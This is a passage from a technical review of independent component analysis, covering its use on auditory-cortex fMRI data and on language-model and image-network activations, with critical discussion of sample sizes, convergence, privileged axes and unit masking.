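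Most ICA algorithms use a contrast function to approximate negentropy. Norman-Haignere and colleagues estimated it directly from a histogram of each component's voxel weights. They took two components at a time, tried a grid of rotation angles and kept the best angle. They repeated this for all pairs until no rotation improved the result.

They explain that this was possible because they had more than 10,000 voxels. A histogram bin that should hold 1% of the observations would contain about 111 voxels, with a typical error of 10%. With the 165 sounds as observations, the same bin would contain one or two, with a typical error of nearly 80%. A histogram with 20 bins also overestimates negentropy by roughly 0.06 for 165 observations, which is almost as much as the true negentropy of a Laplace distribution (0.07), but by less than 0.001 for 11,065 observations.

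The voxels are not fully independent observations, however. In later human fMRI data from the same line of work, the correlation between voxels fell by 75% over a distance of 6.5 mm. The 2015 analysis placed voxels on a 2 mm grid, so a patch of cortex 6 mm square contains nine of them. If we count each patch as one observation, about 1,200 remain, which is still more than 30 times k² for six components.

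It would also have been doubtful to assume that the components' profiles were independent across sounds. Listeners assigned each sound to a single category, so components selective for these categories would have dependent profiles, as with the earlier stimulus set of faces, tools and houses.

### The six components

Norman-Haignere and colleagues kept six components, which explained more than 80% of the response variance that was repeatable between scans. Adding more components worsened predictions of left-out data. They numbered the components by how well standard acoustic measures explained them, starting with the best explained. The last column gives the correlation between a component's profiles in independent scans.

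| Component | Sounds with a high response | Main location | Test–retest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | low frequencies | primary auditory cortex | 0.94 |
| 2 | high frequencies | primary auditory cortex | 0.88 |
| 3 | rapid changes over time | near the border of primary cortex | 0.70 |
| 4 | sounds with pitch | near the border of primary cortex | 0.93 |
| 5 | speech | beside primary cortex | 0.98 |
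| 6 | music | in front of and behind primary cortex | 0.92 |

Component 5 responded at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, although all the listeners were native English speakers, so it probably reflects the structure of speech and not its meaning. Of the 30 sounds with the highest response in component 6, listeners had classified 28 as music. The other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

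The algorithm had no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels lay, so both could be used to check the results. The maps of the first two components matched the known layout of high and low frequencies in primary auditory cortex, and the maps of all six correlated between people more than expected by chance.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with random subsets of 100 sounds. The median correlation with the original profiles was above 0.95 for every component. Some agreement is inevitable, as with split units, but a random direction in six dimensions has an average correlation of only about 0.7 with the nearest of six orthogonal components. The result therefore supports the rotation as well as the subspace.

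To check that the results did not depend on forcing the voxel weights to be uncorrelated, they built a second model without that constraint. It assumed the weights followed a Gamma distribution, which is skewed and allows no negative values, and it gave very similar components. The first algorithm could have found distributions less sparse than a Gaussian, yet all six sets of weights were skewed and sparse, and this held in independent data. Searching for non-Gaussian weights and assuming sparse ones therefore gave much the same components in this dataset, so the dispute over independence matters less here.

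The most demanding check used new stimuli. Eight of the ten people returned to hear speech and music, both intact and cut into 30-millisecond pieces that the experimenters had rearranged. Norman-Haignere and colleagues kept the old voxel weights W and estimated the components' responses to the new sounds from the new data D:

R = DWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

Component 5 responded more to intact speech than to scrambled speech, and component 6 responded more to intact music than to scrambled music. The first four components showed little difference between intact and scrambled sounds. This comparison is the test on held-out samples described in the previous section, and the prediction was specific enough that the results could have contradicted it.

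The decomposition found a music component that would have been hard to see in single voxels. When Norman-Haignere and colleagues selected the voxels with the strongest weights on this component, it accounted for only 49% of the voxels' total absolute weight, and the pitch component accounted for another 20%. In the voxels with the strongest speech weights, the speech component accounted for 70%, which may explain why earlier researchers had found speech-selective regions more easily.

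### Follow-up studies

Norman-Haignere and colleagues attribute the number of components, six, to the resolution and noise of fMRI and to how much the sounds varied, so the auditory cortex may have more than six kinds of response. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (2022), Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues used electrodes inside the skull and a different statistical method, and again found separate responses to speech and music. This is good evidence that neither response was an artefact of voxels or of the original algorithm. They also found a neural population that responded to singing but not to instrumental music or speech, which had not appeared as a separate component in 2015.

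A clear response profile over natural sounds can still be misleading, because many features of natural sounds occur together. For example, speech has a typical rhythm, so a neuron that responds only to the rhythm will appear selective for speech. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, addressed this by synthesizing a counterpart for each of 36 natural sounds. Averaged over the whole sound, each counterpart had the same frequency content as the original and the same variation in that content, but the counterparts often sounded unnatural. Primary auditory cortex responded almost equally to both versions. Regions outside it, including those selective for speech and music, responded quite differently to the two, so the matched properties could not fully explain their selectivity.

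Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, played natural sounds and synthetic counterparts to ferrets. They recorded blood flow with ultrasound and could distinguish about eight components before overfitting to noise. Two resembled the human components for high and low frequencies. Another responded preferentially to speech, but probably because of acoustic properties that are common in speech, since ferret auditory cortex responded almost equally to the natural and synthetic sounds. Without the synthetic sounds, an analyst could easily have called it a speech component.

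In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) ran the same 165 sounds through 19 trained audio models and compared the models with two fMRI datasets, one from 8 people and the other from 20. They measured how well each model stage predicted the voxel responses but did not decompose the activations. Each stage gives a matrix with 165 rows and one column per unit, so one could apply the 2015 method to networks using the same sounds.

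### What carries over to artificial units

Network activations mostly lack the measurement noise found in brain recordings. A voxel responds differently when a person hears the same sound again, and Landemard and colleagues report a test–retest correlation of only 0.44 for the human fMRI data before denoising. A network in its usual inference mode gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, apart from rounding. This is an advantage, but it rules out a convenient way to choose k. In fMRI, one can stop adding components when they no longer predict a repeated scan. In a network, every component would pass that test, including one that fits accidents of the particular 100 inputs, so the repeated measurement has to use new inputs.

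Norman-Haignere and colleagues also discarded voxels with unreliable responses, keeping 64% of those that responded to sound. Researchers who study neural networks have no reason to filter units this way.

Spatial smoothing is common in fMRI and can hide small structures. Zhan, Pallier and colleagues (2023), in *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, scanned 21 English–French bilinguals with voxels only 1.2 mm wide. When they smoothed the images by 6 mm and averaged over people, the usual word-selective region was missing. In the unsmoothed images, every participant had small word-selective patches near the region's expected location. The patches' positions varied between people, so averaging probably caused much of the loss. Artificial units need neither smoothing nor averaging over people. The closest equivalent is averaging over positions in a convolutional layer,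 where neighbouring positions share much of their input. This can blur a component in a similar way.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues could pool voxels from several people without matching them between people, because everyone had heard the same sounds. One could pool networks the same way, by recording ten of them, trained from different random starts, on the same 100 inputs and joining their matrices side by side. With one layer of 4,096 units from each network, a decomposition across units would have 40,960 observations. This helps only if the networks share sample profiles, which one can check by seeing whether the components have substantial weights in each network. Pooling adds no information about other inputs.

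The most important difference is why the weights are non-Gaussian. Each voxel averages hundreds of thousands of neurons. If neurons with different preferences were scattered at random, this averaging would make the voxel weights almost Gaussian. For example, averaging 100,000 independent weights with an excess kurtosis of 3 would leave an excess kurtosis of 0.00003. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that the weights are sparse because neurons with similar preferences cluster together, so each group contributes strongly to only a small share of the voxels.

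Artificial units involve no such averaging, so their weights can be sparse without any clustering, provided that features align with single units. Training is more likely to produce this alignment in neurons that each have their own nonlinearity than in the residual stream, where later layers can read from any direction. The success of spatial ICA on the brain is therefore encouraging for layers with a privileged basis, but is little evidence that it would work on layers without one. If a feature is as likely to lower a unit's activation as to raise it, the weights will also be symmetric around zero, and will lack the skewness that helped to identify the auditory components.

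## Studies that decompose networks across samples

Most ICA studies of artificial networks treat samples as the observations. Researchers could usually record as many samples as they wanted, so the matrices in these studies have far more rows than columns. The studies show what a decomposition across samples can find when data are plentiful, and only some of their results apply to a matrix with 100 rows.

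### Word embeddings, image networks and an early baseline

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary its own vector, so the words are the samples. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA*, found interpretable axes in word embeddings, and several groups have since done the same. The vocabulary size limits the number of samples. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens, or about 65 for each of its 768 dimensions.

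*ICA Lens* includes a similar analysis of the language model Qwen 3.5 2B Base. "King" and "queen" both score high on a component for royalty. "Queen" also scores high on a component for women, but none of the strongest components for "king" is for men. The familiar arithmetic king − man + woman ≈ queen would not show this asymmetry.

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ICA with other methods on image networks. They first built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, so they knew what a good method should find. ICA recovered all three attributes, PCA missed the angle, and two other methods found none.

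Dey and colleagues then passed a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each photograph. With 16 components, ICA found all seven attributes they expected in each of the first two layers, such as edge angle and green/red contrast. PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. They judged which attributes each method found by looking at synthetic images for each component, and warn that people tend to notice the attributes they already expect.

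They also suspected that far fewer than a million images would be enough, but didn't test this. Theory suggests they were right, since for k = 16 components, k² is only 256 and even k⁴ is about 65,000.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that people could interpret the most important principal components of the image network AlexNet more easily than its most important neurons. This is a good reason to look beyond single units, but it does not favour decomposing across samples over decomposing across units, because PCA gives the same components for X and its transpose.

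ICA does not always do well. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 image classifier by the average similarity between the five images that activated each direction most. Directions from k-means clustering, which groups images with similar activations, scored higher than those from ICA or PCA. This measure probably favours clustering, because the centre of a cluster points towards a group of similar images. It also ignores how a direction responds to all other images.

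ICA long had a reputation as a weak baseline for language models, partly because of Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), who introduced sparse autoencoders as a way to find interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. They found its features more interpretable than those of classical methods, including ICA. *ICA Lens* points out that they used scikit-learn's standard FastICA, which often fails to converge when fitted to language model activations. Poor fitting could therefore explain some of the gap, but *ICA Lens* does not rerun the original comparison.

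### How ICA Lens fits its components

Sida Liu and Feijiang Han, who developed ICA Lens, applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded the residual stream at one million token positions, drawn at random from a collection of 10,000 documents. They then fitted the components as follows:

1. Divide each activation vector by its length.
2. Subtract each unit's mean and whiten the data, at first keeping as many components as there are units.
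3. Run FastICA with the log cosh contrast, up to a maximum number of iterations.
4. Accept the fit if every component has stopped changing. Failing that, accept it if 95% of the components have stopped changing, and flag the others as unstable.
5. If the fit fails both criteria, halve the number of components and try again, stopping at 16.

The first step reduces the influence of a few token positions with extremely long activation vectors. It also discards information about length and makes each feature's strength depend on the other features active at the same token. Suppose a token activates one feature with strength 3 and another, at right angles to it, with strength 4. The vector has length 5, so normalisation reduces the first feature's strength to 0.6, whereas it would have been 1 without the second feature. The sample profiles may therefore be dependent after normalisation even if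 they were independent before it.

With a million rows from GPT-2 Small, FastICA on unnormalised activations met the strict criterion in 2 of 12 layers. Normalisation raised this to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10. The rule allows up to 38 of 768 components to remain unstable. Liu and Han keep the unstable components for inspection but avoid relying on them as evidence.

Token positions from the same document are not independent observations, and each document contributes about 100 of the million positions on average. This matters little for a component that responds to the word "after", but more for one that responds to a topic. If a topic runs through a whole document, the effective number of observations is closer to the number of documents, about 10,000.

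### Are the components more than chance?

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of the normalised activations along three kinds of direction. Random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. Directions from public sparse autoencoders were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian.

ICA has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The test also evaluates ICA on the directions used to compute each component's score, which cancel the contributions of the other components, but evaluates sparse autoencoders on their dictionary directions, which do not. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method finds better features.

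The size of the kurtosis is more informative. Among 50 randomly chosen GPT-2 components, the median excess kurtosis is about 24. By the earlier estimate for noise spikes, searching a million rows of pure noise in 768 dimensions would typically give only about 0.6, so chance is a poor explanation for most of these components.

Even a million rows may be too few for the larger models. One component in layer 2 of Qwen is numbered 1,940, so ICA kept more than 1,900 components there. Efficient algorithms need on the order of k² observations, which is nearly four million in this case, ignoring constants. Component 1,940 responds to the word "end" and has an excess kurtosis of 268, far above the noise level of about 4, but weaker components in the same layer are less certain.

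The public sparse autoencoders provide some independent support, because other researchers trained them with a different objective. For each of the 50 GPT-2 components, Liu and Han found the most similar direction in the autoencoder for the same layer. The median cosine similarity was about 0.44, and the highest was 0.75. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a best match of only about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions. The component that responds to the word "water" had the weakest match, at 0.10, which is no better than chance. It could still be real, since the two methods don't necessarily find the same features.

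### What people could recognise in the components

To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, leaving out any that had not converged. Expert annotators studied the texts on which each component scored highest, then wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not.

For example, they labelled one GPT-2 component "gaming language". It scored 21.5 on a sentence advising players not to fight before the dragon unless their "jungler" was ready, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

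| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts. The tests fully supported 121 of the labels and partially supported the other 6. However, this expert had seen the original labels, so the second round was not blind. The audit also included no labels for random directions, principal components or single units for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 85% success rate is due to ICA.

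Six of the eight components without a clear label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with only one of the 127 with high-confidence labels. At least two of the six came from Qwen layers with more than 1,000 components, where noise alone could typically produce an excess kurtosis of about 1. ICA returns as many components as we ask for, so these may be leftover directions that it had to include.

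Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs to respond. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The most non-Gaussian components therefore tend to represent single words or short phrases, which are also the easiest to label. An analyst who keeps only the highest-kurtosis components could miss features that depend on a longer passage.

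### Tests on SAEBench

Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a set of tests originally designed for sparse autoencoders. Its sparse probing test measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a category, such as world news. It selects the features that differ most between articles inside and outside the category, trains a linear classifier on them and tests it on other articles. Because ICA components can be positive or negative, each counts as two features, one for each sign.

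ICA was competitive with the public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. If ICA and PCA keep every dimension of the same data, they span the same space, so only the choice of axes can explain the difference between them. In these tests, ICA's non-Gaussian axes concentrated information about categories better than PCA's high-variance axes did.

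The other test, targeted probe perturbation, changes the activations by setting the features most associated with a category to zero. It then compares the effect on that category's classifier with the effect on the classifiers for other categories. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of features.

With more features removed, the sparse autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. *ICA Lens* attributes this to the size of the dictionaries. For GPT-2 Small, 500 features make up about a third of all the signed ICA features, so removing them inevitably disturbs other categories. *ICA Lens* also warns that the test can be sensitive to its settings, so the test's results should not be the only evidence.

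The most basic limitation that *ICA Lens* acknowledges is that ICA can return at most one component per dimension, whereas a sparse autoencoder can have many more features than dimensions. If a layer's fit succeeds only with fewer components than dimensions, edits to its activations also have to rely on an approximate reconstruction. Liu and Han have so far analysed only the token embeddings and the residual stream, which show what information is present at a layer but not what the layer changes. They leave model steering and automatic component labelling to future work.

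### Convergence does not show that there are enough samples

Liu and Han repeated the GPT-2 fits with different numbers of rows. The table shows how many of the 12 layers converged, and its last column gives my estimate of the excess kurtosis of a typical noise spike. The estimate assumes that each fit kept all 768 components, the number the procedure starts with.

| Rows | Strict criterion, raw activations | Strict criterion, normalised | 95% rule allowed, normalised | Excess kurtosis of a noise spike |
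| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 587 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.6 |

With normalised activations, more layers met the strict criterion with 1,000 rows than with a million. The 1,000-row fits also needed the fewest iterations, 2,177 in total over the 12 layers, compared with more than 3,000 for each of the other row counts. Convergence doesn't show that a fit had enough samples, since by that measure 1,000 rows would be better than a million.

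Noise may explain why the smallest fits converged so easily. With 1,000 rows, a typical noise spike has a higher excess kurtosis than any of the 150 components in the audit, and FastICA can easily reach such spikes.

However, kurtosis exaggerates the problem, because the fits used log cosh, which gives less weight to extreme values. The average log cosh of a Gaussian variable with unit variance is about 0.375. A typical noise spike lowers this average by 0.24 with 1,000 rows, but by only 0.02 with 10,000. A real feature that is simply on or off would lower it by about 0.20 if its excess kurtosis were 24, the median in the GPT-2 audit. So noise still produces directions that score better than a typical real component with 1,000 rows, but generally not with 10,000.

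This calculation shows what could have happened in the small fits, but we would need to see their components to know whether it did. *ICA Lens* does not compare the components recovered at different row counts or from different random starts. The labels and the SAEBench results apply only to the large fits, so we can't use them to judge whether the components from 1,000 rows mean anything.

### Fitting few components to few embeddings

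Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, had to work with much smaller datasets. They studied 25 embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their datasets consisted of pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation, and the smallest had 80 pairs.

For each model and dataset, they ran ICA on all the texts together, then measured how much the two texts in each pair differed on each component. If a model represents language along a single direction, for example, the difference between an English sentence and its French translation should fall mostly on one component. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if the difference is spread evenly and approaches one if a single component accounts for all of it. They checked whether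 models with more concentrated differences did better on standard benchmarks.

In preliminary tests, fits with many components either failed to converge or showed no concentration. Myntti and colleagues attribute this to their small, homogeneous datasets and report their main results with 32 components. They note that ICA needs at least as many embeddings as components, but this is only an algebraic minimum. For 32 components, k² is 1,024, and the two smallest datasets have far fewer embeddings than that.

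| Dataset | Embeddings | Embeddings divided by k² | Excess kurtosis of a noise spike | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tatoeba (translations) | 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| WebFAQ (questions and answers) | 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.16 to 0.76 |
| ARCChallenge (questions and answers) | 1,874 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| RTE3 (contradicting statements) | 180 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
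| SummEval (documents and summaries) | 160 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 0.18 |

The correlations are for embeddings made without a special prompt, and the ranges cover different languages. Correlations did not rise consistently with the number of embeddings. WebFAQ had as many embeddings as Tatoeba but much weaker correlations, and RTE3 had moderate correlations with only 180 embeddings. The weak result for SummEval could come from too few samples, or the models may not represent the difference between a document and its summary along a few directions. We can't tell which from these data.

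ICA found something useful in the small RTE3 dataset, but this may have been an easy case. Half of the texts are first statements and half are contradictions, and a direction that separated them cleanly would have an excess kurtosis close to the minimum of −2. To check what ICA had found, Myntti and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each statement was matched with a contradiction from another pair. For English RTE3, the correlation only changed from 0.41 to 0.44. The result therefore seems to depend on a general difference between the two groups of texts, which one might also find by subtracting their means. Finding one difference is much easier than recovering 32 separate components.

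For translations between English and Greek, shuffling reduced the correlation from 0.90 to 0.22. Myntti and colleagues conclude that ICA had captured a signal specific to each pair. Another explanation is that shuffled sentences also differ in meaning, which spreads their differences over more components even if the language component stays the same.

They also restarted ICA eight times on the translation data for four of the models. Two models gave a stable main component in all ten languages, one in nine and one in seven. In one of the less stable cases, six runs converged on one component and the other two on another. These tests used datasets with 5,000 pairs. They did not test the datasets with 80 or 90 pairs this way, although instability is a greater risk there.

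Asking for many components from a small dataset prevented convergence in this study, whereas in ICA Lens, GPT-2 fits with 1,000 rows and 768 dimensions converged more often than larger fits. Failure to converge is a useful warning, but convergence doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

### Testing the method on 100 samples

We could test this directly with the released ICA Lens components. We would draw 100 token positions from new documents, run ICA with different values of k, and compare the unit weights with those from the million-row fit. We would repeat this with many sets of 100 positions, and use random rotations of the same k directions to measure how closely the weights match by chance.

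We could also decompose the same 100 rows across units. But using the million-row components to compare the two orientations would favor decomposing across samples, because that is how those components were made. A fairer test would compare how well each orientation's components predict something about new texts, such as whether they discuss video games.

I expect a decomposition across samples to recover only a few of the components. The GPT-2 fit used a million rows for 768 components, which is about 1.7 rows for each unit of k², where k is the number of components. At the same ratio, 100 samples would allow only 7 components.

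Many of the original features would also be missing from the data. For example, the GPT-2 component for "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298. If we treat it as either on or off, it is active on about one token in 300, so it has a 72% chance of being absent from 100 random positions. We could choose texts that contain the word, but only if we already suspected that the network had a feature for it.

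## Studies that decompose networks across units

Decomposing a layer's activations across units reveals little if the units are arbitrary axes. We therefore start with studies that test, without using ICA, whether single units are more meaningful than random directions.

### Where the architecture privileges single units

Each multilayer-perceptron (MLP) block of a transformer expands its input into thousands of hidden neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a matrix that returns it to the width of the residual stream. Applying the nonlinear function along axes other than the neurons' own generally gives a different result. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative values with zero, the output is (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs 45 degrees counterclockwise, apply the function and rotate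 back, we get (1, −1).

The residual stream has no such function. We can rotate it without changing the model's predictions by changing every matrix that writes to it and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Normalization layers act on single units, but we can first move those operations into the neighbouring matrices. So the architecture gives us no reason to expect meaningful units in the residual stream.

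Training might still produce them. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that one cause may be the training algorithm Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. If a few MLP neurons then supply most of the input to one dimension of the residual stream, that dimension may inherit their tuning.

### Rotation tests

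We can test for privileged axes by comparing two systems, X and Y, that respond to the same stimuli:

1. For each unit of Y, find the unit of X whose responses correlate with it most strongly on one part of the stimuli.
2. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on the remaining stimuli, and average over the units of Y.
3. Rotate X at random and repeat both steps.

If the axes of X are arbitrary, rotating them won't change the average. The average stays above zero even after a random rotation, because each unit of Y is matched to the best of hundreds of directions in X. Only the difference between the averages before and after rotation is evidence of a privileged basis.

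Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced this matching test in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found that the original axes of visual and auditory networks, and of sensory brain areas, matched other systems better than rotated axes did. The original axes also came fairly close to the best match that any rotation could achieve.

Language models show a weaker effect. De Varda and colleagues studied the residual streams of 12 models from six families. They used 627 sentences to compare each model's units with those of other models and with fMRI responses in the brain's language areas. They also compared the units with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

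| Target | Gain in correlation from using the original axes | Cases with a gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
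| Category membership of nouns | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Perceptual ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The gains are small but consistent. Between language models, for example, the average correlation rises from 0.25 on rotated axes to 0.27 on the original ones. The gain is similar when the two models differ only in their random seed.

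De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest correlation, to see how much better the axes could be. For the linguistic features, the best rotation reached average correlations between about 0.59 and 0.78, far above those of the original axes. The gap was smaller for the brain data. Over all language-responsive voxels, the correlation for the original axes was about a third of the way from that of a random rotation to that of the best one.

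A single rotation could match all the linguistic features nearly as well as a separate rotation for each. However, there were only 23 labels and ratings to match, and each model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An optimizer can fairly easily align 23 axes with 23 different targets if the targets don't depend too strongly on each other, so this result doesn't show that every feature in the model has its own orthogonal direction.

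The axes became more privileged during training. In five sizes of the language model Pythia, the gain between two models with different seeds averaged 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end. It grew most after about step 30,000 of 143,000. This supports the earlier suggestion to use a copy of the model with random weights as a control, because that copy's residual-stream axes should carry almost no special meaning.

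In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found that image networks trained from different random starts do not converge on the same axes, even when wide. The axes agreed more when the networks shared frozen early layers.

This doesn't contradict the rotation tests, because axes can be partly similar across networks without being the same, and a correlation of 0.27 is far from exact agreement. Brown and colleagues also found that networks are not invariant to rotations of their representations, so axes can matter within a network even if another network uses different ones. A decomposition across units only requires the axes of the network under study to be privileged. Agreement between networks matters when we try to match single units from one network to another.

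### Could partial alignment be enough for ICA?

The rotation tests match units to targets by their responses over stimuli, but ICA across units requires components whose weights over the units are far from Gaussian. The closest evidence for such components is a separate test by de Varda and colleagues, who trained a linear readout for each linguistic feature and measured the kurtosis of its weights over the units. In all 12 models, the kurtosis was higher on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones.

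But readout weights correspond to the unmixing operator that scikit-learn stores in `components_`, not to the unit weights that ICA across units estimates. A feature that affects many units can have a sparse readout if a few of those units are enough to detect it. The readouts also used labels, which an exploratory ICA would not have.

Partial alignment could still give ICA enough to work with. Suppose that a feature puts 10% of its squared weight on ten of 4,096 units, in equal parts, and spreads the rest over the other units like Gaussian noise. The feature's direction then has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of the ten axes, yet its excess kurtosis over the units is about

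4,096 × 0.1²/10 + 3 × 0.9² − 3 ≈ 3.5

which is slightly more than a Laplace distribution has. With 100 samples and a signal strength ℓ of 50, estimation noise would reduce it to about 1.0. With ten components, that is still well above the level of roughly 0.2 expected from noise over 4,096 units. The rotation tests don't tell us how many features are this concentrated, but we shouldn't dismiss ICA across units merely because single units are poor detectors.

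Preprocessing can make units appear privileged. In most of the 12 models, the first token of a text had an activation vector orders of magnitude longer than those of other tokens. De Varda and colleagues removed this token because it inflated the results. One extreme unit can similarly dominate a decomposition across units, as in the earlier example of a unit stuck near 50.

### Functional networks in three language models

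Two papers apply methods for finding functional brain networks to language models. In the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues recorded the outputs of every MLP block in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They treated these outputs as fMRI signals, with tokens as time points.

The dimensions that the paper calls neurons are the outputs of the MLP blocks, not the hidden neurons inside them. They are recorded after the matrix that projects back to the width of the residual stream, so GPT-2 has 12 × 768 = 9,216 of them. No nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so the evidence from the residual stream is more relevant here than the argument about nonlinearities.

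The texts were news items, encyclopedia articles, mathematical problems and computer code. Liu and colleagues first took 100 texts from each dataset, joined their activations and ran ICA to obtain ten template networks. Each network consists of the units whose weights on one component exceed a threshold. They then decomposed the activations from 100 more texts, one text at a time, and compared the resulting networks with the templates. Two networks matched if they shared more than 20% of their combined set of units. The next table shows the total number of matches across the ten templates.

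| Model | Units | News | Encyclopedia | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 9,216 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 73,728 | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-base | 114,688 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Each dataset supplies 1,000 networks, ten per text. GPT-2 had 1,021 matches on code, so some networks matched more than one template. One encyclopedia template had 208 matches in 100 texts, so some texts contained several networks that matched it. The matches between components were therefore not one-to-one, and the threshold of 0.2 was lenient enough to count fairly different networks as the same.

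Matches fell sharply in the larger models. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions among more networks, so ten components can't separate them, and that short texts may not contain enough tokens to extract more components. This is plausible, but they didn't show that longer texts and more components restore the matches. So far, the evidence that functional networks recur is good in GPT-2, mixed in Qwen and almost absent in ChatGLM.

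### Could high-variance units explain the matches?

Chance overlap between random groups of equal size can't explain the matches in GPT-2. The news networks in one experiment contained 15 to 72 units each. Two random groups of 37 units out of 9,216 would share 0.15 units on average, but an overlap of 0.2 requires 13 shared units.

Units with unusually high variance are a more plausible explanation. A unit's weight in the mixing matrix grows with its scale, and Liu and colleagues do not describe dividing each unit by its standard deviation. A few units that vary much more than the others could therefore exceed the threshold in many components, whatever those components represent.

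The sizes of the networks make this more likely. The ten news networks contain 366 units in total, counting a unit once for each network it belongs to. In a related experiment, the ten networks from the same dataset cover only 86 different units. If they are the same networks, the average unit belongs to about four of them. Two random groups of 37 units drawn from a pool of 86 would share about 16, for an overlap of 0.27. Random groups drawn from a common pool of high-variance units would therefore pass the threshold.

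This explanation also has a problem, because if the same pool of units dominated every text in the larger models, those models should show many matches too. They would show few only if the pool changed between texts or each network contained only a small part of it. Standardizing the units before ICA would be an easy test of the explanation, as would comparing each network with random groups of units that have similar variances.

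### What masking does to performance

If a functional network matters to a model, switching off its units should damage performance more than switching off other units. In GPT-2, Liu and colleagues compared switching off ten functional networks, containing fewer than 2% of the units, with switching off a random 15%. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

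| Test | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.577 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.810 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.600 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| AG News (topic) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
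| SQuAD (question answering) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

The functional networks did more damage than a random 15% of units on every test, despite containing far fewer units. Group size can't explain this, since a random group as small as the networks would presumably do even less damage.

Masking the networks one at a time had very uneven effects. On AG News, masking one network of 15 units lowered accuracy from 0.861 to 0.675, while masking another of the same size only lowered it to 0.848. Masking the largest network, which has 72 units, lowered accuracy by just over one percentage point. Six of the ten networks could each be masked alone with little damage.

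A few critical units might account for most of the effect. Masking one network of 36 units lowered accuracy on AG News to 0.575, and masking all ten networks lowered it only slightly further, to 0.556. Three other networks also did serious damage when masked alone. If the four networks contributed separately, masking them together should have had a much larger effect, so they may share the same critical units. A random 15% of all units would include about five of any 36, but could easily miss two or three critical ones. Only 86 units are in question, so this could be tested by masking each one individually.

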